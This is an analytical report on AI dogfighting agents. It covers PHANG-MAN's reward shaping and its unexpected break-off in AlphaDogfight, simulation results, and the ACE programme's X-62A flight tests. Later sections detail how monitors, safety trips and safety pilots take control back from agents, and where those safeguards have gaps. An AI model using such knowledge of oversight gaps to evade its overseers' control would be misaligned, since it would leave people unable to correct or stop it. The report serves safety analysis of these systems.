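The hard deck was the only limit that the agent could not offset by scoring more hits. The combination of penalty and limit worked well. In 300 evaluation fights, the version Lockheed Martin entered in the final never lost by going through the hard deck, and it won eight because its opponent went through it. In a real aircraft, separate software or a pilot would have to enforce the limit.

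### Why PHANG-MAN broke off at 800 feet

Heron's agent beat PHANG-MAN 16 to 4 in the final match. According to Lockheed Martin's analysis, PHANG-MAN did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange in most of the fights, though Heron's agent often came out of it with very little health left. PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more hits, but from farther away, so they did less damage on average. It also tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it usually reached a strong attacking position.

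Pope and colleagues suspect two causes. First, they had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten when training the shooters, because fights otherwise ended so soon after the first hit that the agent had little to learn from. With that much health, no single pass can be decisive, so it makes sense to prepare for the next one. Second, the agent had no information about its opponent's health. In the conference paper, they add that there was no reward for finishing an opponent off, so the agent may have learned to "give away near victories".

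Both explanations are plausible, but the printed range factor is a more direct one. The table compares the contest's damage rate with the reward PHANG-MAN's networks received for a hit.

| Distance | Contest damage per second | Aggressive Shooter, per step | Conservative Shooter, per step | Selector, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 800 ft | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
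| 900 ft | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 ft | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,200 ft | 0.72 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 ft | 0.40 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,500 ft | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Close hits did the most damage in the contest, but PHANG-MAN's reward gave almost nothing for a hit inside about 900 feet. The red gun term, which penalised being in the opponent's line of fire, stayed at full strength down to about 500 feet. In a head-on pass at 800 feet, the Aggressive Shooter gained 0.04 per step for hitting its opponent and lost 3.8 for being in the line of fire. An agent that maximises this reward should turn away at the point where PHANG-MAN did.

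The reward also helps explain the long-range hits. The Conservative Shooter and the selector earned as much for a step of hits from 2,700 feet as for one from 1,200 feet, although the longer shots did only a sixth of the damage. Pope and colleagues write that the selector's gun terms resemble the contest's damage formula and so keep the agent aligned with the score. The terms roughly match the formula on where the zone lies, but not on which shots in it are best.

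Under the contest's rule, 23 percent of the damage available in a head-on pass comes between 800 and 500 feet. Heron's agent often survived with little health left, so those last 300 feet may well have decided several fights. Nobody has tested this by retraining PHANG-MAN with a different range factor. The range factor could also be misprinted, since the equations contain other errors, but it matches the observed 800 feet, which makes a misprint less likely.

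If this explanation is right, PHANG-MAN is a clear example of DeMay and colleagues' warning that a shaped reward fixes part of the solution in advance. Its designers had in effect instructed it to stop shooting at 900 feet, an instruction Heron's agent did not have.

Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin view the same behaviour more favourably. They think PHANG-MAN could become a trustworthy co-pilot or wingman where self-preservation comes first and nose-to-nose attacks are ruled out. This view has some merit, since human pilots also avoid such attacks. But PHANG-MAN did make head-on attacks and broke them off much later than training rules allow, and the trials did not test it alongside a human.

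### Results in simulation

To choose an agent for the final, the team ran each of the thirteen versions through 100 fights against each of three opponents: the first version of PHANG-MAN, the Conservative Shooter alone and the Aggressive Shooter alone. The team picked these opponents because they resembled earlier agents from rival companies. Each set of 100 fights used 50 starting positions, each flown from both sides. A version's score was its total wins minus its total losses, so the maximum was 300.

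Lockheed Martin entered agent 9b, which scored highest, at 134. Agent 10, whose selector was trained on only the two gun terms, without the track-angle and altitude terms, scored 91. Agents 11a and 11b used agent 10's flying policies but restored the track-angle and altitude terms.

| | 9b | 10 | 11a | 11b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 191 | 150 | 179 | 184 |
| Losses | 57 | 59 | 60 | 58 |
| Neither won | 52 | 91 | 61 | 58 |
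| Losses through the hard deck | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wins minus losses | 134 | 91 | 119 | 126 |

The comparison does not establish that the two missing terms accounted for the 43-point difference. Agent 10's Control Zone policy trained for four weeks, one week longer than agent 9b's. Agent 9b was also the best of thirteen, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Agent 9a, which differed from 9b only in having one day less of training, scored 116.

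If all the fights were independent, luck alone would give the difference between two such totals a standard deviation of about 19 points. The gap of 43 is a little over twice that. The gap between 9a and 9b is no larger than one would expect from two equally good agents.

Agents 11a and 11b are a fairer comparison because they used the same flying policies as agent 10. They scored 28 and 35 points more than agent 10, but their selectors trained from a mix of starting positions that included more of those used in the contest, which could account for some of the difference.

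In the table, agent 10 lost about as often as the others but won less often because more of its fights ended without a winner. Over half of its deficit compared with 9b came from fights with the Conservative Shooter. This is consistent with the track-angle term mainly helping the selector learn how to get into a position to shoot. The altitude term made no visible difference. Agent 10, which lacked it, and agent 11b, which had it, each lost three fights by dropping below the hard deck. The flying policies had already learned to avoid the deck, so the selector probably had little to add.

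Lockheed Martin built all three test opponents, and two were components of PHANG-MAN, the agent being tested. A high score therefore shows that the selector improved on its components. It was weaker evidence of how PHANG-MAN would perform against an agent trained elsewhere, as the match with Heron showed.

PHANG-MAN beat the human pilot 5–0 by taking aggressive shots from the front and side and exploiting the pilot's mistakes. Five wins in five fights is compatible with a true win rate as low as 55 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. But Pope and colleagues mention that PHANG-MAN was one of four agents to win 5–0, and twenty fights without a human win are hard to attribute to luck.

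The four results also make the 5–0 score weak evidence about PHANG-MAN's particular design, since the contest's conditions favoured all the agents. The display did give the pilot some help, including an icon that pointed towards an opponent outside the field of view and a red flash when the opponent scored a hit.

### A millionth of a difference

The paper reports that moving the agents to a computer with a different type of graphics processor could change the outcome of the same fight, sometimes from a win to a loss or from a loss to a win. The networks, inputs and software were identical, but the outputs differed by about one part in a million.

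Pope and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that the processors round numbers differently. A neural network adds up thousands of products, and computers store each intermediate result with limited precision. If two processors round at different points, their results can differ in the last digits.

A stick movement that differs by a millionth has no noticeable effect by itself, but it slightly changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next observation and then the next action. This happens fifty times a second, while the opponent also reacts to the changed position. If the difference doubled every second, it would grow ten-thousandfold in about 13 seconds. PHANG-MAN was especially sensitive to small differences because a hit depended on a one-degree limit, and because the selector could switch to another policy when two options were almost equally good.

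To remove the digits in which the processors' results differed, the team trained all the policies with observations truncated to six decimal places and actions truncated to two. If one processor computes 0.734281 for the elevator and another computes 0.734282, both send 0.73, and the simulations stay identical.

Truncation cannot remove the problem entirely. If two machines output 0.729999 and 0.730000, truncation turns these into 0.72 and 0.73, making the difference ten thousand times larger. For evenly spread outputs that differ by a millionth, this should happen about once in 10,000 values, or about once every 50 seconds with four controls and fifty steps a second. A short fight would usually come out the same on both machines, but a fight that lasted the full 300 seconds often would not. Pope and colleagues do not report how well truncation worked across processors. It did not obviously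 make the agent worse, since agent 7, without truncation, scored 111 and agent 9a, with truncation in all its networks, scored 116.

The finding limits what a single test can establish. If an engineer replays a fight on another computer, the result may differ even if the agent is the same, and a manoeuvre that looked safe in one run may not recur in the next. Engineers would need many runs, preferably on the type of computer that the aircraft will carry, to learn how often the agent does something dangerous. The finding does not mean that one type of processor made PHANG-MAN a better fighter, since tiny rounding differences may change which fights an agent wins without changing how many. In a real aircraft, no two flights would match anyway, because wind and sensor errors are far larger than a millionth.

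## The ACE flights: what changed when agents flew a real F-16

After the AlphaDogfight final, DARPA (2020) announced that teams in the ACE programme would fight first in harder simulations, then with small uncrewed aircraft, and in 2023 with a full-scale jet. The flight-test company Calspan began converting an L-39, a Czech jet trainer, for the last phase. In February 2022 DARPA was still inviting bids for full-scale aircraft work in a contract notice, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022). The programme later skipped the small aircraft and moved its agents straight from simulators to a full-size fighter, the X-62A. This saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

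The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft, which suits agents that learned in a simulator. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, explains in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) that agents send it commands as if they were still flying the simulated model. Engineers could therefore, in principle, narrow the sim-to-real gap both by correcting the simulator and by adjusting how the aircraft responded.

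### Simulated fights with a wingman

The first new simulation round, Scrimmage 1, took place at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in February 2021. According to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* (2021), two F-16s flown by agents worked together against one enemy aircraft, with a simulated missile as well as a gun. An agent could now shoot its own partner, a danger that AlphaDogfight agents never faced. DARPA therefore restricted the agents to shots with a clear avenue of fire, and programme manager Dan Javorsek wanted to see how they handled this.

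DARPA has not said whether the simulator blocked unsafe shots or only penalised them. If it blocked them, the agents would have learned little about when to hold fire.

Johns Hopkins APL also extended the simulator to two-against-two fights and added unspecified "safety considerations". Neither DARPA nor APL published scores or a reward function from this round, so readers cannot tell whether the new agents cooperated better than Heron's developers had expected Falco to.

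At this point, Javorsek worried most about the move to real aircraft. He said earlier efforts had often failed at this step because their solutions relied on artifacts of the simulation. AlphaDogfight had many such artifacts, including a gun that needed no bullets.

Test pilots also rode in an L-29 jet trainer in this period while sensors measured how much they trusted the AI. A safety pilot in the other seat played the part of the AI by moving the controls, so these were not agent flights.

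### December 2022: a real jet and imaginary opponents

Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, split between ACE and the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). ACE's agents flew dogfights, while AACO's fought beyond visual range. The Debrief reports more than 17 flight hours across both programmes, or about an hour and a half per flight.

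The opponents and weapons were all computer-generated. An agent could fly through its opponent without hurting anyone, so these flights were a safe way to learn how close the agent would come. The agents still had to stay inside the boundaries of the real airspace.

DARPA lists EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL as the suppliers of agents. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed in AlphaDogfight, and Shield AI bought the winner, Heron Systems, in 2021. Lockheed Martin worked on the aircraft but is not on the list, so there is no public evidence that its agent PHANG-MAN, or the agent's published reward, ever flew.

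*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes what ACE's agents observed and controlled. Search, an Air Force test pilot, wrote the paper to introduce a simpler training tool and so has some reason to stress the limits of the existing setup. The agents commanded stick, rudder and throttle, and the F-16's flight control system turned those commands into movements of the control surfaces. The agents received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, so they did not have to find the opponent with radar or cameras. The teams could not change these inputs and outputs, the task or the training method. Search adds that a joint Air Force and MIT team got a new type of neural network, a liquid time-constant network, flying within six months, whereas ACE training can take years.

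Hefron, who had taken over from Javorsek as programme manager, said the December flights ran into no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA has never said what the differences were. The opponents were computer-generated, so errors in tracking them were probably not the cause. More likely, the X-62A responded a little differently from the simulated F-16 or measured its own motion less exactly, but this is a guess.

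### New limits and pass marks

At a briefing in April 2024, Hefron said the early simulations contained no rules on how "not to break the airplane". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the team added structural limits before the live flights. Without them, an agent may learn turns that would overload a real airframe. At the same speed, a 12 g turn has a radius about a quarter smaller than a 9 g turn, so an agent that ignores the limit has an advantage over a pilot who respects it. Hefron also said the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, though some of those wins may have depended on manoeuvres that no F-16 could survive.

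Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025) contains the most specific public list of requirements. In it, Chris Graham, one of the company's lead engineers, gives two "knock-it-off" limits: a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Both are stricter than the ordinary rules for human pilots.

| | AlphaDogfight | Air Force training rules | Shield AI's criteria for the X-62A |
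|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | 1,000 ft | 5,000 ft for unrestricted manoeuvring | 10,000 ft |
| Minimum separation | none | 500 ft by day | 1,000 ft |
| Frontal gun attacks | allowed | banned | not stated |

A limit that ends the fight also needs a penalty. Otherwise, a defending agent that is about to lose could escape defeat by diving through 10,000 feet. AlphaDogfight avoided this problem by counting a breach of the hard deck as a loss. Shield AI does not say how its training treated a breach.

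Shield AI also expected its agent to kill the opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it started on the offensive, and to be killed in fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. The company measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed the gun.

An agent cannot kill a copy of itself in over 90 percent of offensive starts and also die in under 10 percent of defensive ones, because the copy would kill it just as often when the positions are reversed. Shield AI must therefore have tested against opponents that its agent clearly outclassed. It does not name them, so readers can learn little from the percentages about how good the agent was.

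These figures are also pass marks for a finished agent, not the reward it learned from, and many different rewards could produce an agent that passes. The reward functions of the agents that flew are unpublished. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports only that the AI was rewarded for doing the right thing and corrected for doing the wrong thing, and Shield AI writes that fighter pilots helped shape the training objectives. So we know some of the limits ACE added, but not whether they were built into the reward, the simulator's rules or separate software, or how any penalty for a breach compared with the reward for a kill.

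### Closing too fast for a gun shot

A developer has published both the problem and the fix for only one surprise, which was how the agent closed on its target. Graham writes that pilots in early test flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that the agent should approach more slowly as it gets nearer. Engineers built this into training, and according to Shield AI, precision and safety improved immediately in later tests.

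Shield AI does not publish the rule, but simple mechanics show why closure should depend on distance. Suppose an attacker must stay 1,000 feet away and can slow down by 16 feet per second every second, about half a g. At a distance of d feet, the highest closure it can still cancel in time, in feet per second, is

√(2 · 16 · (d − 1000))

The closing speed limit is about 250 feet per second (150 knots) at a range of 3,000 feet, but only half that at 1,500 feet. An attacker that closes at a constant 150 knots must either breach the limit or turn away and lose its aim.

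PHANG-MAN's reward included a related closure term, but it only stopped rewarding a fast approach at short range, without penalising it. Shield AI calls its rule a constraint, which suggests a stronger rule than PHANG-MAN's, though the word could still mean a penalty in the reward.

Graham's account establishes only that the agent passed Shield AI's checks in simulation and still flew in a way that test pilots disliked. The pilots noticed this although it was not among the published criteria, which is a good argument for having them aboard. The behaviour may be related to Falco's head-on charges, since Shield AI had bought Heron and also trains its agents in a league, but Graham does not say from which direction the agent was closing or what in its training caused the problem. He also gives no date, so the opponent may have been simulated.

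Engineers often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the jet was taxiing or already airborne, according to Aerospace America. In the official release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports over 100,000 lines of "flight-critical software changes" across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The War Zone gives the same figure and describes the changes as reprogramming of the agents.

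The number of code changes reflects how hard the team worked, but it is a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining can alter everything about how an agent flies without anyone editing a line of code. The 21 flights also tested many versions of several companies' agents, so a safe flight by one version is only weak evidence that its retrained successor will fly safely.

### September 2023: a crewed opponent

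Over a couple of weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first such tests within visual range. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School designed much of the testing. Two pilots sat in the X-62A, and Hefron compared the experience to flying with a student, because an instructor can't always tell what a student is thinking either.

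The agents first flew defensively, then offensively, and finally nose to nose, an order that makes sense for safety. When the agent defends, the human attacker behind it largely controls the distance between them. When the agent attacks, it controls the distance, but the two aircraft close slowly. In a fast nose-to-nose pass, either side can cause a collision.

Maryann Karlen, deputy commandant of the school, said the aircraft came as close as "2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the X-62A flew at Mach 2. Karlen almost certainly meant the combined speed of two jets flying at about 600 miles per hour each. "Mach 2" looks like the same number rounded up, since 1,200 miles per hour is between Mach 1.6 and 1.8 depending on altitude. Neither figure is likely to be the speed of one jet, because at Mach 2 even a 9 g turn has a radius of about two and a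 half miles, which would make a dogfight nearly impossible. At a combined 1,200 miles per hour, two jets would close a 2,000-foot gap in just over a second.

Some of Falco's simulated passes had come within 100 feet of a collision, so 2,000 feet is a large change. But we can't judge from this how cautious the agents had become, because the testers chose the starting positions and the human pilot was also keeping clear.

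### "No violations" and "near-zero" violations

In DARPA's video about the 2023 tests, a speaker whom The War Zone could not identify says that "in this test campaign, there were no violations of the training rules". Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites the video for the broader claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Both articles rely on the same video, and the statement The War Zone quotes covers only one campaign and one set of rules.

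Shield AI writes that "near-zero safety violations" were a top priority. This need not contradict the official claim that there were no violations. A goal of near zero makes sense in simulation, where an agent flies millions of fights and a few violations are almost inevitable. A few weeks of real flying can easily produce none. Even after 100 engagements without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and DARPA has not published the number of engagements. The X-62A's automatic safety trips may also have contributed to a clean record.

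It also matters which rules the speaker meant. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other in a later flight, in May 2024. Taken literally, that breaches Shield AI's separation limit but not the Air Force's ordinary 500-foot bubble. Shield AI may have set a wider limit so that an agent could breach it slightly and still comply with the Air Force's rule.

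If the training rules in the video included the Air Force's ban on frontal gun attacks, and the agents followed those rules as claimed, they must have given up the shot that won AlphaDogfight, even in nose-to-nose engagements. I think this is probably what happened, but no official has said so.

### How many flights

Published flight counts overlap in confusing ways.

| Source | Flights | What the number covers |
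|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 12 | ACE and AACO together, December 2022 |
| Kohler | 21 | the work from installing the first agents to the first dogfights |
| The War Zone | 21 | ACE, in three test windows from December 2022 to September 2023 |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 21 | flights before the dogfights began |
| Copp | about 24 | "similar flights" after the first dogfight in September 2023 |

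The sources disagree mainly on whether the 21 flights include the September dogfights. Kohler's release and The War Zone's dates suggest that they do, but Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on Hefron's briefing, places all 21 flights before the dogfights. The answer affects how much flying against humans supports the claim of no violations. If the 21 include the dogfights, only a few flights can have been against a crewed jet, because December's flights and a second test window account for much of the total. If they don't, the number of dogfight flights is unknown.

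Copp's figure appears to be a separate, later count, which would bring the total to about 45 flights by May 2024. It could also be a rough count of the same 21 flights.

### Kendall's flight and the withheld results

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A, with a safety pilot behind him. Copp, an Associated Press reporter who was allowed to watch, describes a flight of about an hour, with speeds above 550 miles per hour and turns at 5 g. The U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* mentions only a "simulated threat", but Copp and Kendall both describe a second F-16 with a human pilot. The phrase probably refers to the role this F-16 played.

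After the flight, Kendall said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024) that he pressed a button on the stick to start the automation in each of about 10 or 12 set-ups. The flight tested three versions of the agents, which manoeuvred for a shot with a gun or a short-range missile. Kendall called the contest with a pilot who had two or three thousand hours of experience "roughly an even fight", and thought the automation would have done better against a less experienced one.

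This is the closest thing to an official result. Hefron had declined to give the outcome of the 2023 dogfights because it was classified, and officials told Breaking Defense they were withholding the win-loss ratio for national security reasons. Hefron also argued that asking who won misses much of the tests' purpose. That is fair, since an agent can lose a dogfight and still show that it flies safely, but officials could have made this point and still released the scores.

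Copp's article, published two days after Kendall's flight, reports that some versions of the AI were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". It names no source for this claim and does not give the number of fights, the starting positions or the opponents. The claim is compatible with Kendall's account, because one version may win while another loses. Both statements are weak evidence. Kendall strongly supported the programme and had flown partly to show confidence in it. A dozen engagements are also too few to estimate a win rate precisely, since six wins in 12 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 21 to 79 percent.

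Still, "roughly even" is a much weaker result for the agents than the 5–0 results of 2020. ACE still gave the agents the opponent's state directly, so they kept their information advantage. But the human now had a real cockpit and a clear view instead of a headset, and the agents had to respect structural limits and training rules. Either change, or the sim-to-real gap, could account for much of the difference, and the public evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

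Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone in April 2024 that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 percent of its engagements, but he did not say against whom. He was almost certainly counting simulated fights rather than flight tests. Even 45 flights with a dozen engagements each would give only 540 engagements, and a single loss would push the win rate below 99.9 percent.

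## How control is taken back on the X-62A

An agent on the X-62A sends its commands through a simulation system instead of moving the tail or rudder directly. A pilot or an automatic monitor can switch that system off at any moment, and the jet then flies like an ordinary F-16.

The Air Force built this arrangement in the 1990s, long before it had agents to test. The aircraft, then known as VISTA (Variable-stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), could imitate the handling of other designs, including ones that did not exist yet. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a set of slides from the Test Pilot School and its contractor, lists a Joint Strike Fighter candidate and the X-38 re-entry vehicle among the designs the aircraft had simulated. A new design could turn out to be barely controllable, so the pilots needed a quick way to return the jet to handling they knew.

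### From the agent's command to the control surfaces

The Air Force and its contractors describe the current system mostly in interviews and press releases. The most useful technical sources are the 2001 slides, which cover the original version, and a 2022 safety analysis by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, mostly from the Air Force Research Laboratory and its contractors. Their paper, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analyses a hypothetical formation flight by a neural network on the X-62A or a similar Learjet.

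The agent runs in the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS), which Lockheed Martin added in the 2022 upgrade. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe how SACS passed the aircraft's state to their own software on the jet and converted that software's commands into lower-level ones.

The commands then go to the VISTA Simulation System, which Calspan designed and installed. The system computes how a simulated aircraft would respond and moves the real control surfaces to produce the same motion. Testers use the simulation even when the simulated aircraft is an F-16. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, explains in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) that each F-16 performs slightly differently from the rest of the fleet, and the simulated version removes those differences.

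According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022), the simulation software runs alongside the jet's original flight control computer and does not replace it.

| Part | Normal job | After a disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, running in SACS | Chooses stick, rudder and throttle | Has no effect on the aircraft |
| Simulation system | Makes the jet respond like the simulated aircraft | Off |
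| Safety trips | Compare the jet's state with more than 200 limits | Have done their job |
| F-16 flight control computer | Stands by | Controls the jet's handling |
| Safety pilot | Watches, and can disengage everything | Flies the jet |

Giving an agent control takes several steps. The safety pilot first flies to the right height and speed. The person in the front seat loads the simulated aircraft, and the safety pilot engages it. The person in front then loads an agent from a tablet, and a button starts it. Taking control back requires only one action, which shuts off the agent and the simulation together.

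The safety pilot sits in the back seat, which has all the primary F-16 controls. Hobbs and colleagues say this pilot sits in the front, but the other accounts say the back. In late 2022, only three people were qualified for the job, all of them F-16 instructors with special training on this aircraft. The front seat requires no flying qualifications, which is why Kendall could sit there.

### What happens in a safety trip

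The automatic monitor checks for anything that could take the aircraft outside a safe range. Hobbs and colleagues say it may measure, for example, the position of the control surfaces and how fast they move, the angle of the airflow, the load on the airframe, airspeed, roll angle and roll rate.

The simulation system's limits are tighter than the F-16's, which leaves room to recover. In 2001, the system was limited to 6.8 g, compared with 9 g for an ordinary F-16. The current figure is not public. If it was still 6.8 g in the 2023 dogfights, the agents had to turn about a third wider than an opponent pulling 9 g at the same speed, which would have been a serious handicap.

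This margin also explains why the sources describe the trigger differently. The Air Current, which interviewed chief test pilot Bill Gray, reports that a trip occurs when the aircraft approaches a limit, while Cotting told Breaking Defense that it occurs when the aircraft violates one. Both can be true because a jet that exceeds the experiment's limit is still only approaching the aircraft's own limit.

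If an agent pulls so hard that the load reaches the limit, the monitor disengages the simulation system without anyone having to notice the problem first. This also cuts off the agent. The aircraft then stabilises and control passes to the safety pilot.

Gray, who was a safety pilot for ACE, calls the experience "disconcerting". He told The Air Current that a pilot has to wait a moment because "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then they slowly improve. This is expected, because a trip changes who controls the aircraft but not where it is heading. A jet in a 30-degree dive at 400 knots loses about 340 feet every second. If it takes one second to begin a 5 g pull-out, the jet drops roughly 800 feet before it is level, even though the recovery is going well. A floor of 10,000 feet leaves plenty of room for this.

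The trips seem to offer much less protection against a collision, because every variable that Hobbs and colleagues list describes the X-62A itself and none gives the position of another aircraft. In their planned test, separate software would prevent collisions and keep the jet inside its airspace, with the safety pilot as a backup. They also describe Have Raider, a 2015 project on the same aircraft, in which the safety pilot was the main protection and a collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted.

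The War Zone instead describes the safety trips as part of the agents, with code to avoid collisions and restrict the use of weapons. Gray and Cotting are better sources here because they work with the aircraft, and Cotting told Breaking Defense that the simulation system and SACS are "completely independent" of the aircraft's flight controls. The War Zone may have combined the aircraft's trips with rules that developers gave the agents. Those rules are useful, but they can fail along with the agents.

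In the dogfights, protection against collisions probably came mostly from the agents' training, the separation limit and the pilots in both aircraft. Researchers have since tested software on the X-62A that keeps the aircraft inside chosen boundaries without disengaging the pilot or agent.

### Why tests with unproven agents were "low risk"

The 2022 upgrade, on which the Air Force Research Laboratory spent $15 million, replaced most of the research equipment. The Air Force replaced the old computers, which Cotting compared to 1990s iMacs, changed the operating system and installed new simulation software. But the upgrade did not change the safety trips, which Gray considers "hugely important". He told The Air Current that every flight test had been rated low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

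For this rating, the testers needed to show only that the aircraft would detect a dangerous state and recover from it, whatever the agent did. They did not have to show that the agents were safe, which would have been extremely difficult. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional testing could take hundreds of billions of hours to establish the safety of an autonomous control system.

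The Air Force kept the existing trips when it installed the AI agents, so much of the evidence from earlier flights still applied. The original simulation system made 63 test flights in 1994 and 1995, and the school and its contractors then used it for many experimental designs. The monitor works in much the same way whether an engineer's equations or a neural network moves a control surface too fast.

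The surrounding equipment changed, and a new simulation system could in principle have interfered with the old protections. The school therefore flew the upgraded jet in autumn 2022, before any agent flew it, to check that the F-16's own controls still worked, which Cotting described as "proving that none of that broke".

The same separation explains how engineers could rewrite agents overnight. Thurling and Landers describe the original simulation computers as not critical to the safety of flight, so engineers could change the software and have the jet ready in under an hour. Kohler calls the ACE changes "flight-critical", which seems to contradict this. The agents were critical to how the jet flew, but its safety did not depend on them in the same way.

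In DARPA's video on the 2023 tests, a speaker says that the safety features allowed "elevated technical risks". This is consistent with Gray's statement, which is about a different kind of risk. An agent could be very likely to fly badly and fail the test without putting the people aboard in much extra danger.

Gray's argument is convincing for loss of control and structural damage, which the trips were designed to prevent. It is weaker for collisions. Dogfighting is dangerous even between human pilots, and Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s in recent decades. A low rating for the dogfights must have depended on careful set-ups and alert pilots, not only on the trips.

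The Air Force had fewer of these advantages in July 2023, when it flew learned agents on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes three protections: limits on the size of each command, automatic shutdown of the agent at certain speeds and altitudes, and a remote pilot who could disable it.

The analysis found gaps in all three safeguards. The command limits could not stop dangerous combinations of inputs or oscillations that grew over time. The team could not easily change the shutdown limits, so it could test the shutdown only by flying to the real limits. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the agent was not always in control when the display read "autonomy mode." Unlike a remote pilot, a safety pilot aboard the X-62A can at least feel the aircraft move.

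### What officials have said about interventions

According to Kohler's official release, no test pilot needed to use the safety switch in any of the dogfights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control away from the AI in the flights before the dogfights either.

These statements cover only one way in which an agent can lose control early.

| Event | Who or what acts | What is public |
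|---|---|---|
| Pilot disengagement | The safety pilot | None in the 2023 dogfights or the flights leading up to them |
| Automatic safety trip | The aircraft's monitor | No count |
| Knock-it-off | Any participant, or a preset condition | Two of Shield AI's criteria, but no count |

The most important gap in the public record is the number of safety trips. The statement about the safety switch would still be true even if the monitor had disengaged an agent ten times. Gray talks about trips from experience, but he has also flown the aircraft in other experiments, so his remarks do not establish that an agent ever caused one.

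A human pilot who hears a knock-it-off call stops manoeuvring, but an agent can't respond to the call unless its designers built it to. Someone in the X-62A presumably had to switch the agent off. Crews also do this at the end of every normal set-up, as Hobbs and colleagues describe for their planned test, so stopping early by the ordinary method might not count as using the safety switch. Officials have not explained how they counted uses of the switch.

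We should not read such statements too literally. Hatch and Kozaitis write in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls "throughout the entire test flight", but Kendall said he pressed a button on the stick to start each set-up. They probably meant that nobody took over from the agent during an engagement.

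With no pilot disengagements on record, we can still be fairly confident that the agents did not often fail in ways that pilots noticed. Kendall's flight had about 12 set-ups. Suppose that five flights in September 2023 each had the same number, for a total of 60. If the agents had needed a pilot to step in during one set-up in ten, the chance of seeing no interventions would have been about 0.2 percent.

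The record cannot show that failures are rare enough for routine use. After 60 set-ups without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If all 21 flights had 12 set-ups each, again without an intervention, the upper limit would be 1.2 percent. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such set-ups. These figures are also too favourable, because they treat every set-up as a test of the same agent.

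If no pilot used the safety switch in a dogfight, the flights also provided little evidence of how well a pilot could recover when one went wrong. The safety trips and the switch have long been used in other experiments, but few of those involved a second jet approaching head-on.

The number of interventions depends on the pilot as well as the agent. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) quotes Valpiani as saying that the agents showed some behaviours "different than what we expect to see". A nervous pilot might have disengaged an agent for odd behaviour that a confident pilot would have allowed.

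### How ACE measured pilots' trust

DARPA planned to study pilots' trust in the agent from the start of the ACE programme, whose announcement promised to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust", according to Defense One (2019). Under ACE's plan, the pilot would manage the wider battle while an agent flew the dogfight. The pilot would have to trust the agent enough to concentrate on the battle, but still check it often enough to notice when it goes wrong.

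Officials use the word trust in two senses. Valpiani defined it for ACE as whether an agent achieves its objectives while complying with the norms for human pilots, which is a property of the agent. The experiments measured pilots' beliefs and behavior. Pilots can trust an agent that doesn't meet Valpiani's definition, or distrust one that does.

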